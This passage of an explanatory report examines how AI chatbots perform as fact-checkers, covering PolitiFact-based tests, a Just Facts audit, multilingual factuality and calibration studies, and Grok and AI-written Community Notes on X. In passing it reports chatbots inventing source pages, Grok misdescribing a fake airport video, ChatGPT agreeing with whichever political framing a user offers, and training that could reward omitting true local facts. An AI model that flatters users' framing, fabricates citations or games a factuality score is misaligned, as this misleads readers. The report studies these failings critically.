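|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | not tested | 85% | not tested |
| o1 | 42% | not tested | 87% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | not tested | 41% | not tested |

The scores from memory are low partly because the models had to choose among several labels. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% right when it had to choose only between true and false.

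The PolitiFact summaries increased the models' F1 scores by 233% on average. F1 combines how many of the claims with a given label a model finds and how often it is right when it uses that label. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the research, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports this as an improvement in accuracy. The gain is large, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, so the models mostly had to copy a label. The smallest model often failed even at that. The models were also poor at recognising when the right summary was missing, in which case they should have said that they lacked information.

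Web search also let models look up the answer in some cases. GPT-4o linked directly to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its responses. The British charity Full Fact avoids this problem by asking chatbots about a claim just before it publishes its own check, which better tests how a checker handles a new rumour. Since it began doing this in February 2026, it has recorded multiple errors, including chatbots mistaking AI-generated political banners for real ones.

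DeVerna and colleagues do not break down accuracy by party, so their results don't show whether the models treat the parties equally. The results also can't show whether PolitiFact treats them equally, because the models are scored against PolitiFact's labels. If those labels are slanted, a model that copies them scores higher than one that corrects them.

A breakdown by party would not show whether a model is biased either. If a model were more lenient than PolitiFact towards Republicans, the model could be too lenient or PolitiFact too harsh. A researcher would need verdicts that don't depend on PolitiFact to tell which.

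### The sources that models cite and trust

DeVerna and colleagues also examined which websites the two GPT search models cited. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports that NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources as generally credible. But the sources leaned left overall, based on who shared each site on Twitter. The researchers used a scale from −1 for sites that only Democrats shared to +1 for sites that only Republicans shared. The most common score was about −0.3, which is also PolitiFact's score, but the sources still leaned left when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

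The scores reflect a site's audience rather than its content, so a government statistics page would get a negative score if Democrats linked to it more often, even if every number on it was correct. Judging whether the citations are biased also requires knowing what else the models could have cited. If most of the reliable pages about these claims are on sites that Democrats prefer, a neutral search would lean left too. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the lean comes from the models, the search engine or the supply of good sources.

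The way models rate news outlets might contribute to bias in their fact-checking. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate the credibility and political leaning of 27 American and 20 German outlets. They compared these ratings with those of experts and with surveys that break down public opinion by political camp. The models' ratings agreed closely with the experts' and less with the public's. All three models came closest to the views of the centre-left on American outlets, but the pattern varied on German ones.

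The expert ratings here come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that one man owns and runs, and they may have been in the models' training data. The site's name appears 88 times in the explanations from one model, GPT-OSS. The measure of agreement also compares only the order in which outlets are ranked, so a model that ranked them in the same order as the site but rated them all more harshly would appear to agree perfectly.

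The sample consists of outlets well known enough to appear in national surveys, so it can't show how a model would rate a small newspaper in Juba. Neves and colleagues also did not test whether the ratings affect which sources a model cites or what verdict it gives.

### A conservative audit of chatbots

One response to doubts about PolitiFact is to test models against a different set of answers. *Artificial Ignorance*, an August 2026 article in Issues & Insights by James Agresti, describes an audit by Just Facts, the conservative-leaning American research institute of which he is president. Just Facts asked paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions, each about a falsehood that the institute attributes to the left or the right.

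One question is whether government funding per college student has risen or fallen since 2000, after inflation. It has risen by 31%. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had said it fell, but they left out federal money. Another is whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as President Trump has claimed. It ranked fifth among 36 developed countries in 2020.

| | Correct on falsehoods from the left | Correct on falsehoods from the right |
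|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75% | 94% |
| Gemini | 76% | 91% |
| Claude | 81% | 91% |
| Grok | 84% | 73% |

The study's design has several strengths. Just Facts wrote down its plan before asking any questions, used new accounts so that the chatbots could not adapt to a known user, and published every question, answer and source. Many of the questions depend on official statistics, which leave less room for opinion than a grade such as "half true". Just Facts also reports that only ChatGPT's gap is statistically significant.

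The percentages are based on small samples. They and the total of 74 wrong answers are consistent with a split of 67 questions on the left's falsehoods and 33 on the right's. If so, ChatGPT made 17 errors on the left's falsehoods and 2 on the right's, and Claude made 13 and 3. Two more errors on the right's falsehoods would have lowered a chatbot's score there by 6 points.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether the two sets of questions are equally hard. If the left's falsehoods in the test are more widespread, or depend on finer distinctions, a neutral chatbot would get more of them wrong. One question is what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The answer is under 1%, but someone who knows the much higher annual figures for families short of food could easily choose 10%. All four chatbots answered it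 correctly, so it didn't affect the gap, but others like it may have. Just Facts could check by giving the test to well-informed people from both parties.

The answer key is open to the same objection as PolitiFact's ratings, though less so for the questions about simple statistics, because Just Facts decided which falsehoods to include, which side they belong to and what the right answer is. One question is about which group had the higher total death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials. The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but so few people died in either group that the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered "vaccine", which Just Facts scored as a falsehood from the right because the answer in its key is "about the same". Claude's answer is correct about the recorded numbers but misleading about what they show, so whether it counts as a falsehood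 depends on how one reads the question.

In a later exchange that did not count towards the score, Claude said that real-world evidence had since reversed the finding. Just Facts called this false because it ranks randomised trials above studies of the general population. That ranking is a judgement about evidence, and another institute could have written a different answer key. Just Facts asked five academics to review the study, and four replied favourably, but it chose the reviewers itself.

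The institute's finding about sources depends less on politics. The chatbots gave 419 sources, and by the institute's count only 46% existed and supported the answer. It found no sign that the pages at 86 of the web addresses had ever existed. This doesn't conflict with the figure of nearly 99% for the GPT search models, because NewsGuard rates whole sites, and a chatbot can invent a page on a reputable site.

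The results point in the same direction as another audit of the same four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI asked the chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained a factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, and Grok's mostly leaned right. Because the two audits used different questions and judges, they are better evidence together than either is alone, though each relies on its own graders.

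An overall measure of political lean can still obscure different kinds of failure. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a pair of prompts, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini stayed neutral. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it was given, so its apparent politics on this subject depended on the user's wording.

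## Tests of factuality scores and of models' confidence in their own answers

Professional fact-checkers never see most chatbot output, so developers estimate its accuracy with automatic factuality scores. Some operators also use a model's own confidence to decide which answers to show. Automatic scoring can count true statements about one country as errors. A model's confidence can be the same in two languages even when its answers are correct much more often in one of them.

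### How a true statement counts as an error

The best-known factuality score is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies. A language model splits the biography into short statements with one piece of information each. The software then fetches passages from the person's English Wikipedia article, and a model judges whether they support each statement:

factuality score = supported statements / all statements

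Suppose a chatbot writes biographies of two governors, one American and one South Sudanese. Each biography contains ten statements, eight of them true.

| | American governor | South Sudanese governor |
|---|---|---|
| True and in English Wikipedia | 8 | 5 |
| True but missing from English Wikipedia | 0 | 3 |
| False | 2 | 2 |
| Share that is true | 80% | 80% |
| Factuality score | 80% | 50% |

The three missing facts might be the governor's home village, a first job as a teacher and a term on a county council. The score counts all three as false, so a researcher would conclude that the chatbot knows much less about South Sudan.

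Scoring software adds errors of its own. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a text scored against itself does not always get 100%. It also warns that the judging model may be weaker in some languages than in others.

### Scores in nine languages

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, had GPT-4 write biographies of the people who led each country in 2015, in nine languages. GPT-3.5 translated the biographies into English, and a version of FActScore checked them against English Wikipedia. These are the average scores by the leader's continent:

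| Language | Africa | Americas | Asia | Europe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62% | 64% | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 64% | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| Swahili | 64% | 64% | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| English | 61% | 63% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| French | 60% | 66% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Bengali | 58% | 57% | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Arabic | 49% | 56% | 49% | 52% | 52% |
| Korean | 48% | 50% | 49% | 48% | 49% |
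| Chinese | 45% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 49% |

Shafayat and colleagues conclude that the model knows more about Western leaders, because scores are highest for the Americas in six of the nine languages. But "the Americas" includes Latin America, and the gaps between continents are small. The average scores across the nine languages are 59% for the Americas, 58% for Europe and 57% for both Africa and Asia.

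The language of the biography matters more, though not always in favour of English. Spanish, German and Swahili biographies scored slightly higher for accuracy than English ones, although the paper's summary gives English the advantage. English biographies did contain more correct facts, because GPT-4 wrote longer ones in English. Bengali biographies had a similar share of correct facts but were much shorter.

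Measurement error may explain some of the 13-point gap between English and Chinese. Shafayat and colleagues translated English biographies that people had already checked and ran their software on the translations. The software scored the Chinese versions 4 points too low on average and the English originals about 1 point too high. If the same errors occurred in the main test, they account for about 5 of the 13 points. The gaps between languages also depend on the model. GPT-3.5 scored 12% in Bengali and 57% in English, while GPT-4o scored 58% in both.

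National leaders are a favourable case, because English Wikipedia covers them fairly well. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that many local politicians have no English article, and that they treated English Wikipedia as the most authoritative source even though other researchers have found a Western slant in it.

When the researchers switched the reference to translated articles from the Arabic, Bengali, Chinese or Korean Wikipedia, the scores moved further from the human judgements, and shorter articles produced larger errors. Even in a test limited to people with unusually long articles in each language, the Swahili articles averaged 866 words, compared with 5,003 for the English articles on the same people. Combining several editions reduced the error, but this can't help when a person's only article in any edition is a few lines long.

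### Measuring confidence against accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers take the confidence that a model states or, if a question has fixed options, the probability that it gives to the option it chooses. They then sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

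calibration error = sum over all bins of (n_k / n) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in bin k, and n is the number of all answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers in each of two languages, A and B, always with 95% confidence. It gets 80 right in A and 40 in B. All the answers fall into one bin, so the errors are:

- A alone: |80 − 95| = 15 points
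- B alone: |40 − 95| = 55 points
- A and B together: |60 − 95| = 35 points

An operator who looks only at the combined figure might lower every confidence score to 60%. The combined error would then be zero, but the scores would be 20 points too low in A and 20 points too high in B.

The operator could instead report 80% for A and 40% for B, which removes the calibration error in each language. A reader of language B still couldn't tell the 40 right answers from the 60 wrong ones, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful for sorting answers.

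Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for eight model families on multiple-choice questions in *Beyond the Final Layer*. Llama 3 had a calibration error of 8 points in Yoruba and 18 in Spanish, but it got only 27% of the four-option Yoruba questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It looked better calibrated in Yoruba because its confidence there was also low.

The calibration error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Llama 3's average error was 5 points in English and 23 in the other languages, mostly because it was underconfident outside English. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. An operator who withheld low-confidence answers would suppress too many of Llama's correct answers outside English and let through too many of Aya's wrong ones.

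### Confident errors about local facts

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, including English, Thai, Malay and Russian. Native speakers used local sources to write the questions, which cover subjects such as history, customs and idioms and each have one short answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro got 68% right, GPT-5.5 got 55%, and the weakest models got 25%.

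The models also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%. The calibration error was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration "reasonable", but its error seems too large for that description.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave wrong answers to only 22% of the questions, the lowest share of any model, because it gave no definite answer to 39%. Its combined score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, was 69 in French, 17 in Thai and 11 in Chinese. Choosing it for its caution might therefore benefit only French users.

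The confidence results are alarming, but they are probably exaggerated because of how Chen and colleagues selected the questions. Annotators were encouraged to try their questions on commercial models before submitting them. Three models then answered each question five times, and reviewers rechecked the questions the models usually got right, revising or replacing some.

This kind of screening can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If reviewers drop 800 of the questions it got right as too easy, 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones remain. The model's confidence is still 90%, but its accuracy is now 50%. The screening for MSQA was milder, since reviewers kept many easy questions, but it pushed the results in the same direction.

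The instructions may have raised the models' confidence as well. They told each model that it was a cultural expert with "encyclopedic knowledge", but also warned it not to overstate what it knew.

The confidence test also seems to have been harder than the main one, or marked more strictly. Gemini-3.1-Pro's calibration error was 39 points, but a model that gets 68% right and is always overconfident can have an error of at most 32 points, since confidence can't exceed 100%.

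Gemini-3.1-Pro came first in the main test and was also the judge that marked it. This apparent conflict of interest probably made little difference, because people who rechecked 600 answers agreed with the judge on 98% of them, and the figure was the same for Gemini's own answers. Mistakes in 2% of the marks can't produce a 40-point gap.

The recheck only compared each answer with the reference answer, though, and the reference can be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test whose answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when the model's answer of eight was correct. Fixing this and similar errors raised measured accuracy by 3 or 4 points. Before the correction, these right answers had looked like overconfidence. Answer keys about obscure local customs may well contain more such mistakes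 than keys about famous athletes.

MSQA is good evidence that a model's high stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on hard local questions. Chen and colleagues report calibration errors by model and not by language, so their results are not evidence that models are more overconfident in Thai than in English.

### The same questions in fourteen languages

A comparison between languages requires questions that are equally hard in each. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) achieved this in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* by giving 25 models the same items in English and up to 13 other languages. These were decision models, which are language models trained to return a probability for each option in a fixed set. Software can act on these probabilities directly, for example by accepting answers above a certain confidence and passing the rest to a person.

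Accuracy was lower than in English for every model in every language. On average it fell by 3.5 points, while confidence fell by only 1.8. Du and colleagues then set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the accepted English answers were right, and applied it to the other languages. The table shows some of the results:

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that were right |
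|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

Among accepted answers, a Tamil speaker would thus get twice as many wrong ones as an English speaker, with no warning. The loss of accuracy in Tamil varied widely by base model, averaging 15 points for the eight models built on Qwen3.8 and 4 points for the 13 built on Gemma 4.

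Training in English may contribute to the problem. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) cites research by Huang and colleagues in which training a model to follow instructions in widely used languages raised its confidence in less-used languages without a matching increase in accuracy.

### Sentiment in Indonesia's regional languages

Before opening the test data for *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) registered a prediction that calibration would be worse in Indonesia's regional languages than in Indonesian. They had Jev, a commercial decision model, label the sentiment or emotion of sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into languages such as Javanese, Buginese and Madurese.

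Contrary to the prediction, Jev's calibration error was 3.6 points lower in the regional languages in one dataset and 2.0 points lower in another, with no clear difference in the third. Jev was much less accurate in some of these languages, by up to 37 points in Buginese, but its confidence fell by roughly the same amount.

Fadli and colleagues also ranked the model's answers from most to least confident and measured how many errors appeared near the top. On all three datasets, the ranking was worse in the regional languages. Discarding the least confident tenth of the answers would therefore remove fewer mistakes in Buginese than in Indonesian, even if average confidence matches accuracy in both.

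### Why the three studies disagree

The models in MSQA were overconfident by tens of points, while those tested by Du and colleagues were overconfident by about 2 points outside English. Jev was not noticeably more overconfident in regional languages than in Indonesian. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Judging sentiment requires understanding a sentence but no knowledge of the world, and a model given unfamiliar words may assign lower probabilities to all its options. But a question about a mourning custom can be written entirely in familiar Thai words, so the wording would not lower the model's confidence.

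Results within the 14-language study support this. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3, both drops nearly twice the overall average. On reasoning tasks, both fell by 1.4 points. But even the knowledge questions were mostly translated from English exams, so English text covers their subjects well. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found direct English evidence for only 43 of their 913 non-English questions.

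Accuracy also fell more on items translated by people (4.1 points) than on items that Du and colleagues translated with a language model (0.6 points). To rule out differences between tasks, they gave the models the same reading questions in both kinds of translation. The models got 99% right in English, 84% in the human Tamil version and 93% in the machine Tamil version. A developer who machine-translates a test into Tamil may therefore find a gap of 6 points instead of the 15 they would find with a human translation.

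The format also differs. MSQA requires models to produce an answer and then state their confidence as a number, while the decision models choose from a list and were trained to return probabilities. A model that guesses from a list will sometimes be right, which limits how overconfident it can be.

The way calibration error is averaged can even reverse which language has the lower error. When Du and colleagues calculated the error separately for each type of task and then averaged, it was 7.2% in English and 9.5% in Tamil. When they pooled all the tasks, it was 5.2% in English and 5.0% in Tamil. Pooling lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another, much as combining languages A and B did in the invented example.

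Knowledge questions are the closest match to fact-checking. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant test yet, which would use equally difficult local questions from each country without screening out those that models get right.

### Recalibrating one language at a time

Du and colleagues also tested a simple repair called temperature scaling. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model gives two options 95% and 5%, and T is 2, the square roots are 0.975 and 0.224, and the new confidence is

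0.975 / (0.975 + 0.224) = 81%

The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses the T that best matches confidence to accuracy on a sample of labelled answers.

With 500 labelled answers per language, this lowered the average calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%, but with only 50 it brought no improvement. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, it raised the error from 4.8% to 8.9% even with 500 answers. Reusing the English value of T made the models slightly underconfident in other languages.

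An operator can also set a separate threshold for each language. With 500 labelled answers, this brought the accuracy of accepted answers back to almost 95% in every language, but the system accepted far fewer answers. It accepted 86% of the answers in English and only 60% of the answers to the same questions in Tamil. Equal reliability therefore left Tamil speakers with many more unanswered questions, and only a model that is more accurate in Tamil would avoid this. The trade-off is a version of the conflict between fairness measures that Chouldechova described.

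Calibrating a model's confidence for a whole language can also hide differences between regions. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on the meanings of regional expressions in written Chinese. The models averaged 61% on expressions from Taiwan and 32% on those from Singapore, while people scored 83% and 80%. The models also gave some wrong answers with high confidence. If a developer recalibrated a model for Chinese using mostly Taiwanese examples, its confidence would probably still be far too high for Singaporean users. The test covered only the meanings of expressions, though, and the gap might be smaller or larger for facts about Singapore.

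### Readers and confident wording

Most chatbot users see a model's confidence expressed in phrases such as "I think" or "it's definitely" rather than as a percentage, and the effect of these phrases varies between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured both the models' wording and people's reactions to it.

They had three models answer exam questions with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt, and crowd workers who reported advanced skills in the language rated how strong GPT-4o's phrases were. Then, for each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English well. These people saw hard geography questions with only the opening of a chatbot's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The results for GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were:

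| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| People who relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The product estimates how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. It is highest for Japanese, at about 1.6 times the English figure.

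That ranking leaves out how often the model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used it in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. It hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, so at most 41% were strongly worded. Multiplying by these shares gives a risk per answer of about 3% in English, 5% in German and at most 5% in Japanese, so German may be as bad as Japanese on this measure.

However, the hedges protect Japanese readers less than expected, because the bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. One possible reason is that "I think" is a normal way to soften a sentence in Japanese and expresses little doubt. Adding more hedges in every language would therefore help English readers more.

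These figures are rough because they combine error rates from exam questions with people's reactions to geography questions. The models were also instructed to express doubt or certainty, which chatbots rarely do unprompted. Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

### Training a model on its own scores

A slanted score does more damage if developers train models on it. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes a method that samples several answers to the same request, scores each one, and trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. One version scored answers using reference documents, and another used only a model's own confidence. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) adds a step by training reward models on 10,000 examples labelled by FActScore, then using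 them to guide the training of another model.

The original biography of the South Sudanese governor scored 5 out of 10, or 50%. A version that leaves out the three true facts missing from Wikipedia scores 5 out of 7, or 71%, so the training would favour it. After thousands of such comparisons, the model might learn to leave local details out of its answers about places that Wikipedia covers poorly. Its average score would rise, so the developer would see only an improvement.

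Training on confidence could entrench errors instead. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in a draft that repeats a false account printed in many foreign newspapers, and 60% in a draft that gives the correct local account. Training would reward the false draft and make the model even more confident in it.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether either kind of training makes a model's factual accuracy more unequal between cultures, groups or political sides. Fulay and colleagues trained their reward models on statements labelled true or false, not on a model's own scores. The nearest evidence comes from translation. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mending the Holes* that automatic scores of translation quality have blind spots in many languages, and that training on those scores tends to amplify them. They corrected the scores with checks on the words and the language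 of each translation, and the model they trained on the corrected scores outperformed a strong multilingual model by a wide margin across 101 languages.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models favoured their own output more in translation tests involving languages they wrote poorly, perhaps because their writing in those languages was repetitive and easy to recognise. If models also favour their own factual claims more in such languages, their self-scores would be least trustworthy in the languages with the fewest human checkers. Both studies make this risk plausible, but a bad translation differs from a false claim, so the effect still needs to be tested on factual claims.

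### Confidence by group and political side

Most research on unequal confidence compares languages. *Calibrated?* (2026) is the most direct test of whether confidence is less reliable depending on the group a question concerns. It inserted mentions of sexual orientation or religion into medical multiple-choice questions. Most models became less accurate, and their confidence became a worse guide to accuracy even when accuracy changed little. The decline was generally greater when a question mentioned several identities. GPT-5.1 was the most robust model, but its calibration also worsened significantly when a question mentioned homosexuality.

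This study uses minimal pairs with factual answers, which makes it more relevant than two others that are easily confused with it. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found that most models had their largest calibration errors on sentences about trans people and lesbians. Those sentences come from a test of prejudice, with items like "everyone hates Wren because they are" followed by an identity, so they have no factually correct answer. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models played people of different races, genders and ages. Their stated confidence shifted while their answers hardly changed, and Llama 3 and Claude 3 reported lower confidence when playing women. This bias concerns the persona a model plays, and might not appear when a model is asked about women's history.

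There seems to be no published test of whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy equally well on claims that favour the left and claims that favour the right. *Polistemics* (2026) comes closest. It examines how models pass on information about political parties in Germany and the Netherlands, including whether they admit that the evidence is vague or contradictory. The models often answered confidently even when it was. Differences between parties were limited, though larger in Germany than in the Netherlands, and were tied more to particular parties than to the left or right. They shrank when the researchers hid the parties' names, which suggests that the models were drawing on what they had already learned about each party.

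## Fact-checking chatbots in public use and their effect on readers

Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether the post is true. The AI search company Perplexity has a similar bot there. Both reply in public, so researchers can see which claims people want checked, how the bots answer and how often they contradict each other.

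### Who asks, and about whom

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. Most requests were about politics, economics and current events.

People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

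The same researchers had found a similar party gap in Community Notes. Here too, the gap alone doesn't prove bias. It could arise because the parties post false claims at different rates, or because of how users choose which posts to ask about. Suppose each party posts 100 false claims and 900 true ones. If users ask about 50 false and 50 true posts by Republicans, but 20 false and 80 true posts by Democrats, a perfect checker will call 50% of the Republican posts it is asked about inaccurate, and 20% of the Democratic ones.

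Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Musk has advertised Grok as the chatbot with the least liberal slant, so the gap's appearance in Grok too is some evidence that a liberal slant doesn't explain it. But Grok and Perplexity probably learned from much of the same text and search many of the same sites, so they could share a slant.

Disagreement between the bots is more informative, because it sets a minimum error rate even when the truth is unknown. On posts that both bots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one of them was wrong each time, so their error rates on these posts add up to at least 13.6%, or an average of 6.8% each. The real figure is probably higher, because this method can't detect errors that both bots make. (Some contradictions may also come from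 posts with several claims, if each bot judged a different one.)

Renault and colleagues also had ratings from human fact-checkers for a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so that is a fairer standard for the bots than 100%.

If each of the 100 posts counts as one observation, a share near 55% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, which is as large as Grok's shortfall. Comparing everyone on the same posts makes the comparison more precise, and the researchers report that both bots fell significantly short. But although the study covers 1.67 million requests, this sample is far too small to show whether either bot makes more mistakes about one party's posts. Even if half the posts came from each party, a difference in agreement of less than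 about 20 points could be due to chance.

Versions of Grok that developers can query directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. They were not significantly worse than the fact-checkers themselves, though with 100 posts the comparison could have missed a real gap of several points. The results suggest that part of the public bot's shortfall comes from how xAI sets it up on X.

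### One fake video and 312 replies

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv got more than 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) compares the 312 replies Grok gave after users tagged it 353 times under the video. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. In some replies it placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it said the video showed the words "Beirut Airport", though the video contained no such text.

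Before the post had a Community Note, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly accepted that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. An auditor who asked once would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing this error. The replies improved after a note appeared. Grok cited the note 67 times but still sometimes called the footage real.

Grok therefore gets some of its accuracy from Community Notes, one of its better sources, but it may be reducing the number of volunteers who contribute to them. Indicator, a news site that covers fact-checking, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. Compared with that projection, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes, but they don't claim that Grok caused it.

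### Community Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI accounts propose Community Notes, which human volunteers rate by the same rules as any other note. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, evaluated the first seven months for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation. In that time 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total, and their monthly share rose from 0.2% to 12.7%.

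In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran a field trial of their own AI note writer. Grok searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

The two studies seem to contradict each other about how many notes won enough support for X to display them:

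| | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell, all posts | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, the AI writer's posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The likely reason is the choice of posts. X gives AI writers only posts that enough users have already flagged as misleading, while people can write notes about any post. Human notes on the posts in the field trial did twice as well as human notes in general, so much of the AI advantage that Purnell reports could come from easier posts.

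Li and Bakker's comparison, by contrast, puts AI notes at a disadvantage. AI writers have to wait for posts to be flagged, so their notes usually arrive later and collect fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes), and X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21, compared with 0.18). Most people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them the same. Among the rest, the AI note got the higher rating 54% of the time.

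Purnell prefers another measure, the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a final verdict, which was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. This measure corrects for notes that too few people rated, but only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict. It also leaves out notes that the system blocked because their support came mostly from one political side, so an AI writer whose notes pleased only liberals could score very well.

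The field trial says more about political sides, because Li and Bakker used the viewpoint that the Community Notes software estimates for each rater. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. One of their models implies these average ratings:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
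| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. That is generous for the right, where the advantage is about one hundredth of the scale. Their main model treats viewpoint as a continuous number f, negative on the left and positive on the right:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The AI notes' advantage over human notes disappears at about f = 0.55 among right-leaning raters, but only at about f = −1.0 among left-leaning raters. Raters to the right of 0.55 would prefer the human notes, if the assumed curve holds in that range. Part of the reason may be that the AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and CNN more often than human writers did, although its instructions asked for sources from across the political spectrum.

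Raters could also tag notes with reasons for their ratings. They criticised AI notes less often than human notes for being argumentative or biased (15% compared with 22%), but more often for being unnecessary (37% compared with 26%), for example when the software had corrected a joke. They tagged AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. Nobody checked the notes against independent reference facts, so the trial did not establish how many were true.

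These checks are also less independent than they look. Grok cites Community Notes, 2.6% of the human notes in the trial linked to Grok, and Grok gathered the evidence for Li and Bakker's AI notes. So a mistake by Grok could reach readers through a human note, an AI note and the chatbot's own reply. Eight AI bots account for half of X's notes, according to the headline of a May 2026 article that Li and Bakker cite, and this concentration adds to the risk.

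### Readers and chatbots with a political side

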